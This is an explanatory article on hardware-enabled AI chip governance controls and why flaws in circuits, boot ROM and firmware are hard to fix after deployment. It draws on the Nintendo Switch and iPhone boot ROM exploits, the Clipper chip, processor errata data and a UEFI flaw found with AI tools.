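# Why flaws in chip-level AI safety controls are hard to fix after deployment

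## What chip-level AI safety controls are and where they are stored

AI developers train and run large models on specialised processors called AI chips or AI accelerators, many of which are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. A chip-level control is a mechanism in such a chip's circuits or firmware that limits, reports or verifies how or where someone uses the chip. Firmware is code that is stored on a device and runs beneath the operating system, and usually only a version signed by the manufacturer can replace it. The policy literature calls these controls "hardware-enabled mechanisms". Their advocates hope to use them to enforce export rules and, later, international agreements about AI. Like other security mechanisms, they will have flaws. These flaws are harder to repair after the chip has left the factory than flaws in ordinary software, because part of the control may be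 stored where nobody can rewrite it and the chip's owner may prefer that the control stay broken.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for putting controls in chips, which is that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. High-end data-centre AI chips were also less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them leaves nearly all other computing unaffected.

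The more immediate motive for chip-level controls is to stop smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and shipped them to China.

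### The main proposals

Location verification would establish roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its own secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server (300,000 kilometres per second, times 0.01 seconds, halved for the return journey).

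Under offline licensing, a chip stops working or slows drastically unless its owner keeps giving it signed, expiring permissions to compute. An off-switch can build the same requirement deeper into the silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks inside the chip, each of which would block essential functions unless it had a current authorisation.

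Attestation is a report of which firmware the chip is running, signed with a key held in the chip. Workload attestation would extend the report to what the chip has computed, such as how many operations went into a training run or whether a developer ran a particular safety test on a model.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the controls in a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", which would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and sit between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could verify claims about the chip's use or enforce rules on it. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

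Many of the parts needed for chip-level controls are already on sale. Ansari (2026) surveys twenty governance mechanisms from an engineer's point of view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds several of the necessary parts on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. NVIDIA fuses keys into each H100 at manufacture. The chip verifies its firmware at start-up, produces attestation reports, and has counters for arithmetic operations and data transfers. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. CNAS points to an example outside AI, the security module in Apple's phones and laptops, which allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems.

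Location checks have gone furthest in practice. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It uses server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

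Other parts are still only proposals. A licensing scheme would need meters that the chip's owner cannot alter, but users can reset the H100's counters because engineers added them for debugging and performance tuning. Nobody sells an AI chip with embedded off-switch blocks or a guarantee processor, and there is no proven tamper-proof enclosure for a chip that draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat. Ansari classifies on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and the guarantee processor as "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Software-only location checks rank one step higher because they need engineering but no fundamental research.

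This sounds more pessimistic than CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier and much-cited report that found much of the required functionality "already widely deployed", but the two judgements are compatible. Vendors mostly designed the existing features to protect the people who own or rent a chip, and the CNAS report warns that commercial versions do not usually withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close this gap. Ansari's survey allows a further four years before enough chips in the field have the improved features.

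### Six layers, from fixed to changeable

A control usually has several parts stored at different depths in the system, and a part's depth determines who can change it and how quickly. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it after sale | By what act | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The transistors and wiring | Nobody, on chips already made; the manufacturer, on future ones | A respin: a corrected design, manufactured anew | A year to several years, plus the time until owners retire the old chips |
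| Boot ROM | The first code a chip runs, fixed in the silicon at manufacture | As for circuits | A respin, sometimes of only a few layers of the chip | Months to years, plus the same wait |
| Fuses | One-time-writable bits that store keys, identities and counters that can only go up | The manufacturer, usually through signed firmware, where the design leaves spare fuses | Blowing further fuses, which nobody can undo | Under a second, once the command reaches the chip |
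| Signed firmware | Replaceable code stored on the chip or its circuit board | The manufacturer writes and signs it; the owner installs it | An update and usually a restart | Weeks to months to prepare, minutes to install |
| Driver software | The programs through which the host computer's operating system uses the chip | The owner, often with code from the manufacturer | Installing, editing or deleting files | Minutes |
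| Remote server | A computer elsewhere that times replies, issues licences or checks reports | Whoever operates it | A change of code or settings | Minutes to days |

If a control is fixed in a chip's hardware, a correction reaches only chips that have not yet been made. O'Gara and colleagues warn that approaches requiring significant changes to a chip's design could take several years to reach production, while the stock of chips without them grows. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses the guarantee processor, predicts that older hardware will keep running for years with few guarantees or none. A well-equipped laboratory can alter the wiring of a finished chip with a focused ion beam. An attacker could use this method, but it is delicate work done on one chip at a time, so it is not a practical way to repair a fleet.

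Fuses are an intermediate case. Blowing one takes an instant, but the result is as permanent as the wiring, and each chip has a limited number. Designers use them for values that should change in only one direction. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one fuse for each licence a chip activates, so that an owner could never lower the count. They add that this suits only quantities that rise rarely and stay small. In the guarantee-processor design, an attempt to open the enclosure could blow many fuses and permanently disable the AI chip.

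Most near-term proposals put the controls in firmware, because firmware updates can reach chips that customers already own. CNAS suggested in its 2024 report that an update could put an early form of operating licence on exported chips. The proposal for embedded off-switches also followed an earlier firmware version, which its designers had presented as the fastest route to deployment. They moved to circuits because, in their account, a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure could defeat firmware mechanisms. Putting a check in circuits leaves designers with less of an update mechanism to defend, but they must get the check right the first time because they can't fix it later, as they could in firmware.

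Anyone can easily change driver software, including the owner. Cluster-management programs can already report in detail which chips are connected to each other. O'Gara and colleagues think these programs may be the easiest solution when the user is cooperative, but doubt that anyone could use them to enforce restrictions securely without leaving simple ways around those restrictions.

By contrast, the operator of a remote server can correct a mistake in an afternoon without any help from the chip's owner. But changes to the server cannot repair a flaw in the chip itself. If an owner reads a chip's secret key and loads it onto another device, that device can answer the timing messages from an approved location while the real chip works somewhere else, and better timing software will not expose the switch.

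Location verification is one control spread across several layers. The rule that turns a delay into a distance runs on a server. The code that answers the timing message may be firmware. The key that signs the answer may depend on fuses, and the assurance that the firmware is genuine depends ultimately on the boot ROM. The term "software-based" fairly describes what engineers would have to add, but it gives little indication of which faults they could later correct. Lawmakers have so far left the choice of layer open. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would accept mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical ones such as audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition. An industry group has publicly doubted that chip tracking is feasible, but a congressman says Nvidia privately told him it is, according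 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Secure boot, step by step

The upper layers depend on the lower ones through secure boot, a procedure in which each stage of start-up code checks the manufacturer's signature on the next.

In a hypothetical design, an accelerator's firmware contains a licence check. Before making the first chip, the manufacturer generates two mathematically linked keys: a secret signing key, which it uses to put a digital signature on its firmware, and a public key, which can verify such a signature but cannot create one. The factory blows a row of fuses in every chip to record a hash of the public key, a short fingerprint that for practical purposes no other key shares. The firmware is stored in flash memory on the circuit board. The owner can overwrite that memory, so the chip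 needs a way to tell the manufacturer's firmware from anyone else's. When the owner switches the accelerator on, the following happens.

1. A small processor inside the chip starts executing the boot ROM. Nothing has verified this code. It runs first because the wiring leads there.
2. The boot ROM copies the first piece of firmware, the bootloader, from flash into the chip's internal memory, along with a public key and a signature.
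3. It computes the hash of that public key and compares it with the fuses. If the two differ, the chip halts. This stops an owner from supplying a home-made key with home-made firmware.
4. It uses the public key to verify the signature on the bootloader. A change to a single bit of the bootloader makes the verification fail.
5. It compares the bootloader's version number with a minimum stored in fuses and halts if the number is too low. This is rollback protection, which keeps out old versions that carry a genuine signature and a known flaw.
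6. The boot ROM hands control to the bootloader, which verifies the main firmware in the same manner and starts it.
7. The main firmware looks for a valid licence. If it finds one, it enables the computing units at full speed, and the driver on the host computer can begin sending work.

The licence check in step 7 restrains the owner only if the chip is running the manufacturer's firmware, not a copy with the check removed. The bootloader ensures this if the bootloader is itself genuine, which the boot ROM checks. No earlier stage checks the boot ROM, so it can be trusted only if the factory made it correctly and nobody can rewrite it.

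The boot ROM, the fused hash and the verification circuits form this chip's root of trust, which all its other security checks depend on and nothing beneath it checks. Real designs vary in the details. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by Flashbots, a research organisation that works on blockchain systems, describes a root of trust built around a key embedded in the hardware, with a start-up process that checks the firmware. It also mentions that as many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. Trusting that a chip was made correctly can therefore mean trusting several companies.

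How easily a flaw can be fixed depends heavily on where it is in the boot chain. If the licence check has a bug that accepts expired licences, the manufacturer can correct the code, sign a new version and raise the minimum version number. Any chip that has taken the update will then halt if someone tries to load the old version. But if the boot ROM has a bug in step 4 that lets it accept a bootloader with a false signature, anyone who can exploit the bug can start a bootloader that skips step 6 and load firmware with no licence check. The manufacturer can still publish new firmware, but this will not stop the attack, because the intruder's code runs before any firmware starts.

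### Owners who may not want the fix

How much a flaw matters depends on who has the chip and how hard they will try to exploit it. CNAS's 2024 report distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. A publicly traded cloud company that could lose its reputation and export privileges might fit. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. A government that plans to cheat on an agreement it has signed might behave this way. In an openly adversarial setting, attackers will spend very heavily and do not mind being discovered. A buyer of smuggled chips, beyond the reach of the exporting country's courts, comes close to this.

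Here, "adversary" means anyone who tries to get around the control, which could include an otherwise ordinary business evading a regulation. Hardware security has more often dealt with outsiders who attack a user. With chip-level controls, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the users could be the attackers, and they have the chip on their own premises for as long as they like. Evidence of tampering may be enough protection where inspectors can visit occasionally and the owner fears exposure, but it does not deter owners who are willing to tamper openly.

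Software repairs usually rely on owners wanting the fix, but the owner of an AI chip may not want it. When a company publishes a fix for a web browser or an office server, the flaw exposes the owner's own data, so owners may delay the update or never install it, but they seldom have a reason to resist. Some flaws in chip-level controls are similar: if a faulty licence check shuts down chips with valid licences, their owners will want to install the correction quickly. But a flaw that lets a chip run without a licence doesn't harm its owner. Correcting it would take away something useful to the owner, who on most hardware is the person who has to install the correction.

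## Flaws in circuits and boot ROM that no update can reach

When a flaw is in a chip's circuits or boot ROM, even a willing owner has no update to install, because software cannot change either one after the chip is made. MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, explains that a root of trust is useful because intruders cannot alter it, but this also prevents the manufacturer from replacing faulty code or a compromised key inside it. The devices stay vulnerable after the flaw becomes public, and their owners may have to buy corrected replacements.

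### What a respin involves

Removing such a flaw takes a respin, a new production run from a corrected design. Engineers have to find the cause, change the design, check that the change breaks nothing else and order new masks, the stencil-like plates used to project the pattern of each chip layer onto a silicon wafer. The factory then processes new wafers, which takes months for an advanced chip, and the manufacturer tests the new chips before selling them.

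The amount of work depends heavily on how many layers the correction changes. Designers often scatter spare transistors across a chip so that they can later fix a small logic error by rewiring the upper layers and reusing the other masks. A boot ROM correction can change just as few layers, because the pattern of one or a few layers often determines the ROM's contents. If the control needs different circuitry, the manufacturer may have to replace most of the masks and repeat much of the testing.

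Manufacturers call each revision of a chip a "stepping". *Hardware Bugs and Fuzzing* (Yan, 2025), a set of MIT lecture slides, quotes Intel's rule that anyone designing for a given stepping must assume that every documented defect is present on every device. All chips of a stepping come from the same masks, so they share the same design errors, and a corrected stepping does not fix chips from earlier ones.

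The manufacturer can also recall the old chips. Intel did this in the 1990s because of a division error in its Pentium processor, at a cost of $475 million, according to Sarangi, who has studied processor design errors. Pentium owners had a reason to return their chips, unlike owners who benefit from a flaw.

### How often flaws get past testing

Design errors in finished processors are normal. According to Sarangi, almost every modern processor has tens or even hundreds of them, which manufacturers publish after shipment in errata sheets. The largest systematic collection is *RemembERR*, a database of every public erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors between 2008 and 2022. Its 2,563 entries describe 1,128 distinct errors, 743 in Intel processors and 385 in AMD processors. Some of the errors persisted across 11 generations of chips, so even a new design does not always fix them.

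The manufacturers suggested no workaround for 35.9 per cent of the Intel errata and 28.1 per cent of the AMD errata, about a third of the combined list. The share never fixed in chips already sold is at least that high, since many workarounds avoid a bug without removing it. These figures do not show how many bugs the manufacturers corrected in later revisions of the chips. They leave some bugs unfixed on purpose. The hardware news site igor'sLAB counted more than 150 listed bugs still present in Intel's eighth-generation chips, which went on sale in 2017, and noted that manufacturers may never fix a bug that does no harm.

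Most errata are not security holes. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on processor testing, gives two typical examples. In rare conditions an Intel chip can save the wrong address for its arithmetic unit, and an AMD chip can miss an alert meant for debugging. Such bugs survive testing because they often need an unusual combination of conditions. In *RemembERR*, 49 per cent of the errata appear only when two or more different kinds of trigger coincide. Ordinary users seldom hit such a combination by accident, but someone who wants to defeat a chip-level control can search for one.

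Manufacturers report far fewer security flaws in hardware than in software or firmware. Writing for Intel, Bryant (2026) reports in *Breaking the Root of Trust* that the company mitigated 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all found by its own researchers. Of the vulnerabilities that qualified for Intel's bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws, 84 per cent were in software and the rest in firmware. Intel resolved 374 vulnerabilities in total that year, according to SecurityWeek, so hardware accounted for about 6 per cent if that total includes the 21.

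The low count partly reflects how few people can look for hardware flaws, which Bryant says are among the hardest to discover and require specialised knowledge. These flaws can also stay hidden for a long time. SinkClose, which researchers at the security firm IOActive disclosed in 2024, affects AMD processors going back to 2006. Intel also counts ten externally discovered vulnerabilities in AMD processors released since the start of 2023, against one in its own. Intel is not a neutral judge of its main competitor, but its figures show that outsiders keep finding flaws in recent chips.

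Manufacturers put great effort into checking designs before production because they cannot correct these flaws in finished chips. Intel's annual platform security report (2026) describes one method, formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit obeys a stated rule for every possible input, whereas simulation tests only selected cases. Formal verification can also prove that a correction works and introduces no new fault. But the number of possible states grows so quickly that large blocks and whole chips are very hard to cover. Engineers also have to write the rules themselves, and if a rule is incomplete, a design can pass the proof and still contain a bug.

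### Partial remedies

Manufacturers can sometimes contain a hardware flaw without changing the hardware. They have four main ways to do this, and each works only on certain kinds of flaw.

The best-known way to patch a hardware flaw after deployment is a microcode update. Many processors carry out a complicated instruction as a series of simpler steps, and microcode is the stored list of those steps. The original list is in ROM, but the processor also has a small writable memory whose contents can override parts of it. The host computer must load the manufacturer's patch into this memory at each start-up because the patch disappears when the power goes off. Intel processors have supported microcode updates since 1995 and AMD processors since 1999, according to *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019). A hardware vulnerability is therefore not always unfixable. In February 2026,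 for example, Intel issued microcode updates for a flaw it had classified as hardware (Intel, 2026).

A microcode patch can correct only operations that use microcode. Processors execute most simple instructions directly in circuits, which a patch cannot rewrite, and the patch memory holds only a limited number of changes. A patched instruction may also run more slowly because it takes more steps. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* notes that complex design errors still require hardware changes. A patch could help fix a licence check or an operation counter on an AI chip only if the designers had made the relevant part patchable. The patch would also need reloading at every start, usually by a computer belonging to the chip's owner.

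A second remedy is a small patch memory for the boot ROM. As the chip starts, it reads a short list of corrections, often from fuses. Each correction names a location in the ROM and gives its replacement contents. When the processor reaches that location, a circuit supplies the replacement, with negligible loss of speed. But fuses are scarce, so the list can hold only a few small corrections, and it cannot correct anything that runs before the chip has read it. An intruder might also use the memory to alter the boot ROM's behaviour if it stays writable after sale, but locking it at the factory prevents the manufacturer from adding corrections later.

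Manufacturers can also switch the faulty feature off. Sarangi recounts that problems in the Pentium 4 led to the temporary disabling of prefetching, the fetching of data before a program asks for it, in machines with several processors. In June 2017, the hardware news site bit-tech passed on advice that users of two Intel processor families should turn off hyper-threading, which lets one core work on two streams of instructions, until an update arrived. In both cases the chip kept working but lost some speed. That trade-off is reasonable when the faulty feature only speeds up ordinary programs, but switching off a faulty safety control leaves the chip with no control at all. The alternative is to disable the chip's main function too, so that owners who have done nothing wrong lose the use of their chips.

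The fourth remedy is a workaround in code that runs later. Meltdown, a flaw in how Intel processors execute instructions out of order, let ordinary programs read memory that belonged to the operating system. OSDev Wiki's *CPU Bugs* dates the affected chips to 1995. Operating systems worked around the flaw by keeping their own memory map separate from the one programs use, which left little to read. The circuits still have the flaw. Switching between the two maps takes time, so programs that call on the operating system often run more slowly.

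A workaround of this kind helps only if the later code runs unmodified. This condition held for Meltdown because the attacker was a program with fewer privileges than the operating system. A boot ROM flaw that breaks secure boot lets an intruder replace the later code, including any workaround in it.

### Boot ROM flaws in a games console and in phones

NVIDIA, which now makes most high-end AI chips, has already shipped an unfixable boot ROM flaw in the Tegra X1, the chip that runs the Nintendo Switch games console. In April 2018 Katherine Temkin and a hacking team called ReSwitched published a flaw in the chip's USB recovery mode, where the boot ROM did not properly limit how much data a request could ask for. Excess data could overwrite neighbouring memory and let someone with physical access to the console bypass the firmware checks and run any code. Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit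 That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable* reported that more than 14.8 million vulnerable consoles had already shipped.

The Tegra X1 had a patch memory of the kind described above, but Temkin explained that the factory blocked access to the necessary fuses when it blew another fuse to mark each chip as a production unit. Nintendo could therefore write a correction into new consoles on the production line but not into those it had already sold. It seems to have done so by July. According to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018), buyers were by then finding new consoles that resisted the attack, although Nintendo's redesigned hardware had not yet reached the market. That was less than three months after the flaw was published, but Nintendo had longer than that to respond because Temkin had told it and NVIDIA earlier.

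For the older consoles, Nintendo could still try to recognise modified ones when they connected to its servers and ban them from online services. Bans penalised owners who modified their consoles, but they did not restore the check or affect consoles that stayed offline.

Another group, fail0verflow, released its own version of the exploit almost immediately after the disclosure, and a third group was preparing to sell a device that did something similar. A hacker known as smealum remarked that "seemingly everyone had everything for months". So the date a flaw becomes public can be a poor guide to when people began to use it.

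Apple's boot ROM flaws affected more product generations. The checkm8 exploit, published in 2019, affects chips from the A5 to the A11, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. On 18 June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published another exploit, usbliter8, for the A12, the A13 and two related watch chips. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) reports that together they leave every iPhone from the 4S through the 11 with a vulnerability that Apple cannot patch.

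Paganini (2026) recalls in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* that people used checkm8 for years to remove Apple's restrictions from their own phones and to extract evidence from other people's. It later also provided a way around the security chips in some Macs.

Usbliter8 depends on two mistakes in different parts of the chip. The first is in the circuits of a USB controller that Apple obtained from another company, Synopsys. In some circumstances, the controller writes incoming data to the wrong place in memory. The second is in Apple's boot ROM, which fails to turn on the restrictions that should confine the controller to its own area of memory. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) explains why the chips released just before and after these were not affected. The A11's software resets the controller's write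 position after each piece of data, and the A14 and later chips appear to set up the memory restrictions correctly. Surrounding code may therefore prevent a circuit flaw from doing harm, but on the A12 and A13 that code is in the boot ROM, which cannot be updated either.

The A13 also had a defence that the A12's boot ROM lacked. It attaches a cryptographic check to certain addresses in memory, so that an intruder who overwrites one cannot easily divert the program. Paradigm Shift got past this defence by a longer route. The exploit works only with physical possession of the device, a USB connection and a small dedicated circuit board. Paradigm Shift did not show that it directly compromises the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that guards the device's most sensitive keys, but the firm warned that control of the boot ROM could open new ways to attack the Enclave.

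The need for physical possession reassures most phone owners, because the likely attacker is a thief or a police laboratory. It does not stop the owner of an AI chip, who already has the chip, so the work and equipment needed for each chip matter more. Once somebody has written an exploit like usbliter8, others can repeat it on every device of the same model with modest equipment. TechSpot contrasts this with a recent boot ROM exploit for Microsoft's Xbox One, which required interfering with the chip's voltage and was much harder to get working. Both flaws are permanent, but one that needs delicate work on each chip is a smaller threat to a control meant to cover a hundred thousand chips.

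Flawed chips can also stay in use for years after a corrected design is released. Apple's A14, which resists usbliter8, went on sale in 2020, more than five years before the exploit became public. The iPhone 11 has the older A13, whose flaw no software update can remove, yet it can run iOS 26, and TechSpot reports that Apple will support it in iOS 27 as well.

### The Clipper chip

The Switch and iPhone flaws were implementation mistakes, whereas the Clipper chip's most famous flaw was in the design itself. The chip is also the closest historical precedent for a chip-level AI control, because a government backed it to serve an interest other than the user's.

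The US government announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It was meant to encrypt telephone calls and data strongly while letting investigators with a wiretap decrypt them. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed its secret cipher, and the hardware was tamper-resistant. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held one part of a copy. At the start of a conversation, the sending chip transmitted a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that conversation (encrypted with the chip's own key), and a 16-bit checksum, a number computed from other data so that a receiver can detect errors. An investigator could use the serial number to request the chip's key, then use that key to decrypt the conversation's key.

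The scheme depended on users sending the field, so the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had received a valid one. But the receiver did not know the sender's serial number or key, so it could not confirm that those parts were genuine and had to rely on the 16-bit checksum. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that the NSA had given Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, sample cards containing a related chip. He found that 16 bits were too few because they allow only 2^16, or 65,536, values. A user could find a meaningless field that passed the check by trial and error. The receiving chip would then accept the strongly encrypted conversation, but investigators could not use the field to decrypt it. Blaze used only the chip's normal interface and did not have to open the chip or learn its secret cipher.

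A microcode-style patch would not have helped much. The three parts filled the 128 bits exactly (32 + 80 + 16), so a longer checksum would have required a larger field or less space for another part. Either change would have affected the chips at both ends of every call and the equipment built around them. Formal verification that only checked the circuit against its specification would also have missed the problem, because the specification called for a 16-bit checksum.

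The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) played down the finding in June 1994. Its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw did not weaken the protection of users' conversations. It quoted Blaze's draft, which put the delay at 28 minutes, far too long for setting up a phone call. It also said that government researchers had known and accepted that users could nullify the access feature with enough effort, and that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would probably use other encryption.

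NIST was right that the flaw did not harm users, so users had no reason to want it fixed. Even so, Clipper is poor evidence that one flaw can destroy a control. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the scheme's end, but that the scheme would have failed anyway because the database of keys was an attractive target and software encryption was becoming almost free. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the system. Buyers could avoid Clipper more easily than they could avoid a leading AI chip, for which few companies can make a substitute.

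### How long flawed chips keep mattering

If nobody can repair the old chips, the only option left is to wait until better ones outnumber them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates how soon chips with a new hardware control could displace chips without it. Chips with a corrected control displace chips with a flawed one in the same way.

Their estimate has two parts. Adding a change to all leading AI chip designs might take 1 to 4 years. They call this a rough figure, because NVIDIA does not publish its engineering schedules, though some sources put a major redesign at 3 years. After a new generation goes on sale, it takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the old one is no longer useful for developing frontier AI models, according to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute. Adding the lower figures and then the higher ones gives:

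- shortest: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years
- longest: 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

The time to correct a flaw runs from when the manufacturer begins work on the correction. Any time the flaw goes unnoticed, such as the 18 years between the earliest chips affected by SinkClose and its disclosure, adds to the delay.

A narrow respin could shorten the first part considerably. Petrie and Aarne were considering a substantial addition to several manufacturers' chips, whereas a mistake in one manufacturer's boot ROM might need changes to only a few layers of one design. If the factory can write a correction into a patch memory, as Nintendo apparently did, new chips need no respin. If corrected chips went on sale after six months, the total would fall to between 3.2 and 4.4 years. Even an instant correction would leave 2.7 to 3.9 years, because the second part does not depend on how fast the engineers work.

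A quick correction also limits how many flawed chips are sold, since the number keeps growing until the correction is ready unless the manufacturer stops selling the chip. In April 2018 there were 14.8 million vulnerable Switch consoles, and by July TechRadar's *nintendo switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* put the number at nearly 20 million.

The second part depends on how fast the total stock of computing power grows. Old chips lose importance mainly because new ones add so much more computing power, well before the old ones wear out. Suppose, for illustration, that total computing power doubles every *d* years, that all the growth comes from corrected chips and that nobody retires an old one. After *t* years, the flawed chips supply a share of 2^(−*t*/*d*) of the total. If the stock doubles every year, that share falls to about 15 per cent after 2.7 years and 7 per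 cent after 3.9. If it doubles only every two years, the share takes 5.4 and 7.8 years to reach those levels, and the overall range becomes 6.4 to 11.8 years.

Growth in AI computing could realistically slow. Petrie and Aarne say their estimate would be longer if it did, and they doubt the current pace can continue past 2030, because AI computing would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity production. A flaw discovered during a boom would therefore fade faster than one discovered after the boom, when most of the chips anyone was going to buy would already be installed.

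These figures also describe the frontier, where developers compete to train the largest models and have strong reasons to buy the newest chips. Older chips can still run existing models or train smaller ones, and buyers who can't get newer chips because of export rules have a strong reason to keep them. A smuggled shipment of flawed chips keeps its full computing capacity, even as its share of the world's computing power shrinks each year.

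## How a firmware fix travels from discovery to a running machine

A manufacturer can still correct signed firmware after selling the chip, but the correction must pass through several companies, and it protects a machine only after the owner installs it and restarts the machine. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), an article from the chip-technology company Arteris, estimates that developers can fix a common software library and distribute the new version in days or even hours, while device software takes "a little longer". On servers, these device software fixes can take months.

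### The stages of a repair

One company rarely writes all of a machine's firmware. Most server and PC makers build their start-up firmware, called UEFI firmware, from EDK II, open-source code maintained by the TianoCore project. Specialist suppliers such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix use this code in their own products, according to ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026). Machine makers then adapt the result to each model they sell. A fix has to go through the same steps.

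| Stage | Who acts | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher, the manufacturer or an attacker | Somebody has to notice the flaw |
| Fix in the shared code | The shared code's maintainers | Agreeing on a correction, often in secret |
| Adaptation | Firmware suppliers, then machine makers | Fitting the correction to many modified copies |
| Testing | Suppliers and machine makers | Trying the new firmware on each supported model |
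| Signing | Whoever holds the signing key | Internal approval |
| Distribution | The machine maker | Publishing the update and telling customers |
| Installation | The owner | The owner's own tests, then waiting for a convenient time |
| Restart | The owner | Stopping whatever the machine is doing |

A browser maker does most of this alone. It writes, tests and signs the fix, then sends it to a program that installs updates automatically, so the user only has to restart the browser. A cloud company has an even shorter process for updating its own software, because it can try a change on a few servers and undo it within minutes if something breaks.

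Suppliers are often slow to adapt a firmware fix because each keeps its own copy of the shared code, sometimes one it split off years ago. Engineers have to work the fix into code that no longer quite matches the original, and repeat the work for every model the company still supports. Firmware is also large. Matrosov and Pagani (2026), of the firmware security company Binarly, counted about 7.1 million lines in one laptop's UEFI firmware, compared with 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel. They counted lines that a program had reconstructed from the finished firmware, so the figures are only a rough guide to the size of the original code.

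Testing also takes longer, because a failed firmware update is harder to repair. If a browser update fails, the user can download another one. A server whose start-up firmware fails may have no working software left to repair itself, and a technician may have to go to the machine. Signing takes only a moment of computing, but manufacturers restrict access to the signing key, since a thief could use it to sign firmware that every chip would accept.

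The chain can be shorter for an AI accelerator if the chip's manufacturer wrote the faulty code, because it doesn't have to wait for a supplier to fix it. But many customers buy accelerators inside servers built by another company, which may want to test and package the update before passing it on. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, has discussed on its podcast why machine makers' updates often lag behind the first disclosure of a flaw and why owners cannot always act on a chipmaker's advisory.

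### Measuring the exposure

A machine is exposed from the time an attacker could know of the flaw until the machine restarts with the fix. Exposure therefore lasts as long as the repair stages that remain at that first point, which may be less time than the whole repair takes.

Let *a*, *t*, *s*, *d*, *i* and *r* stand for the time that adaptation, testing, signing, distribution, installation and restart take. If everyone keeps the flaw secret until the machine maker publishes its update, the exposure is

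*E* = *i* + *r*

If attackers can learn of the flaw as soon as the shared code changes, it is

*E* = *a* + *t* + *s* + *d* + *i* + *r*

If an attacker finds the flaw first, the exposure also includes the time until a defender finds it and the time the maintainers need to fix the shared code.

The first formula explains why researchers and suppliers agree on embargoes, periods in which they keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. An embargo lets some stages of the repair happen before the exposure begins, though it doesn't make the repair itself faster. Suppose the stages from adaptation through distribution take ten weeks, and installation and restart take another six. A successful embargo then reduces the exposure from 16 weeks to six.

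Open-source code makes embargoes difficult. Maintainers need to publish a fix so that everyone can use it, but anyone can then compare the old and new code and work out what was wrong. Attackers may therefore learn about the flaw before most owners can install an update.

### CVE-2026-97631

This happened to EDK II in October 2026. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-97631, was in the driver that lets a machine load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk. The driver calculated a length wrongly, so an oversized error message from the network could overflow a block of memory. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) gives the fullest account of the discovery. Google and Anthropic both date the mistake to April 2008.

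Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, relays Anthropic's account that the flaw remained even though maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects, which feed a program large amounts of random input, had targeted it.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on the company's Gemini models. Before an engineer looks at the results, the system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Google's technical analysis, *PXEcute*, describes how the engineers then used the flaw in the laboratory to start an unsigned operating system on a machine with Secure Boot still switched on. Secure Boot, the UEFI version of the signature checks described earlier, failed because the attack took control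 of the firmware that does the checking.

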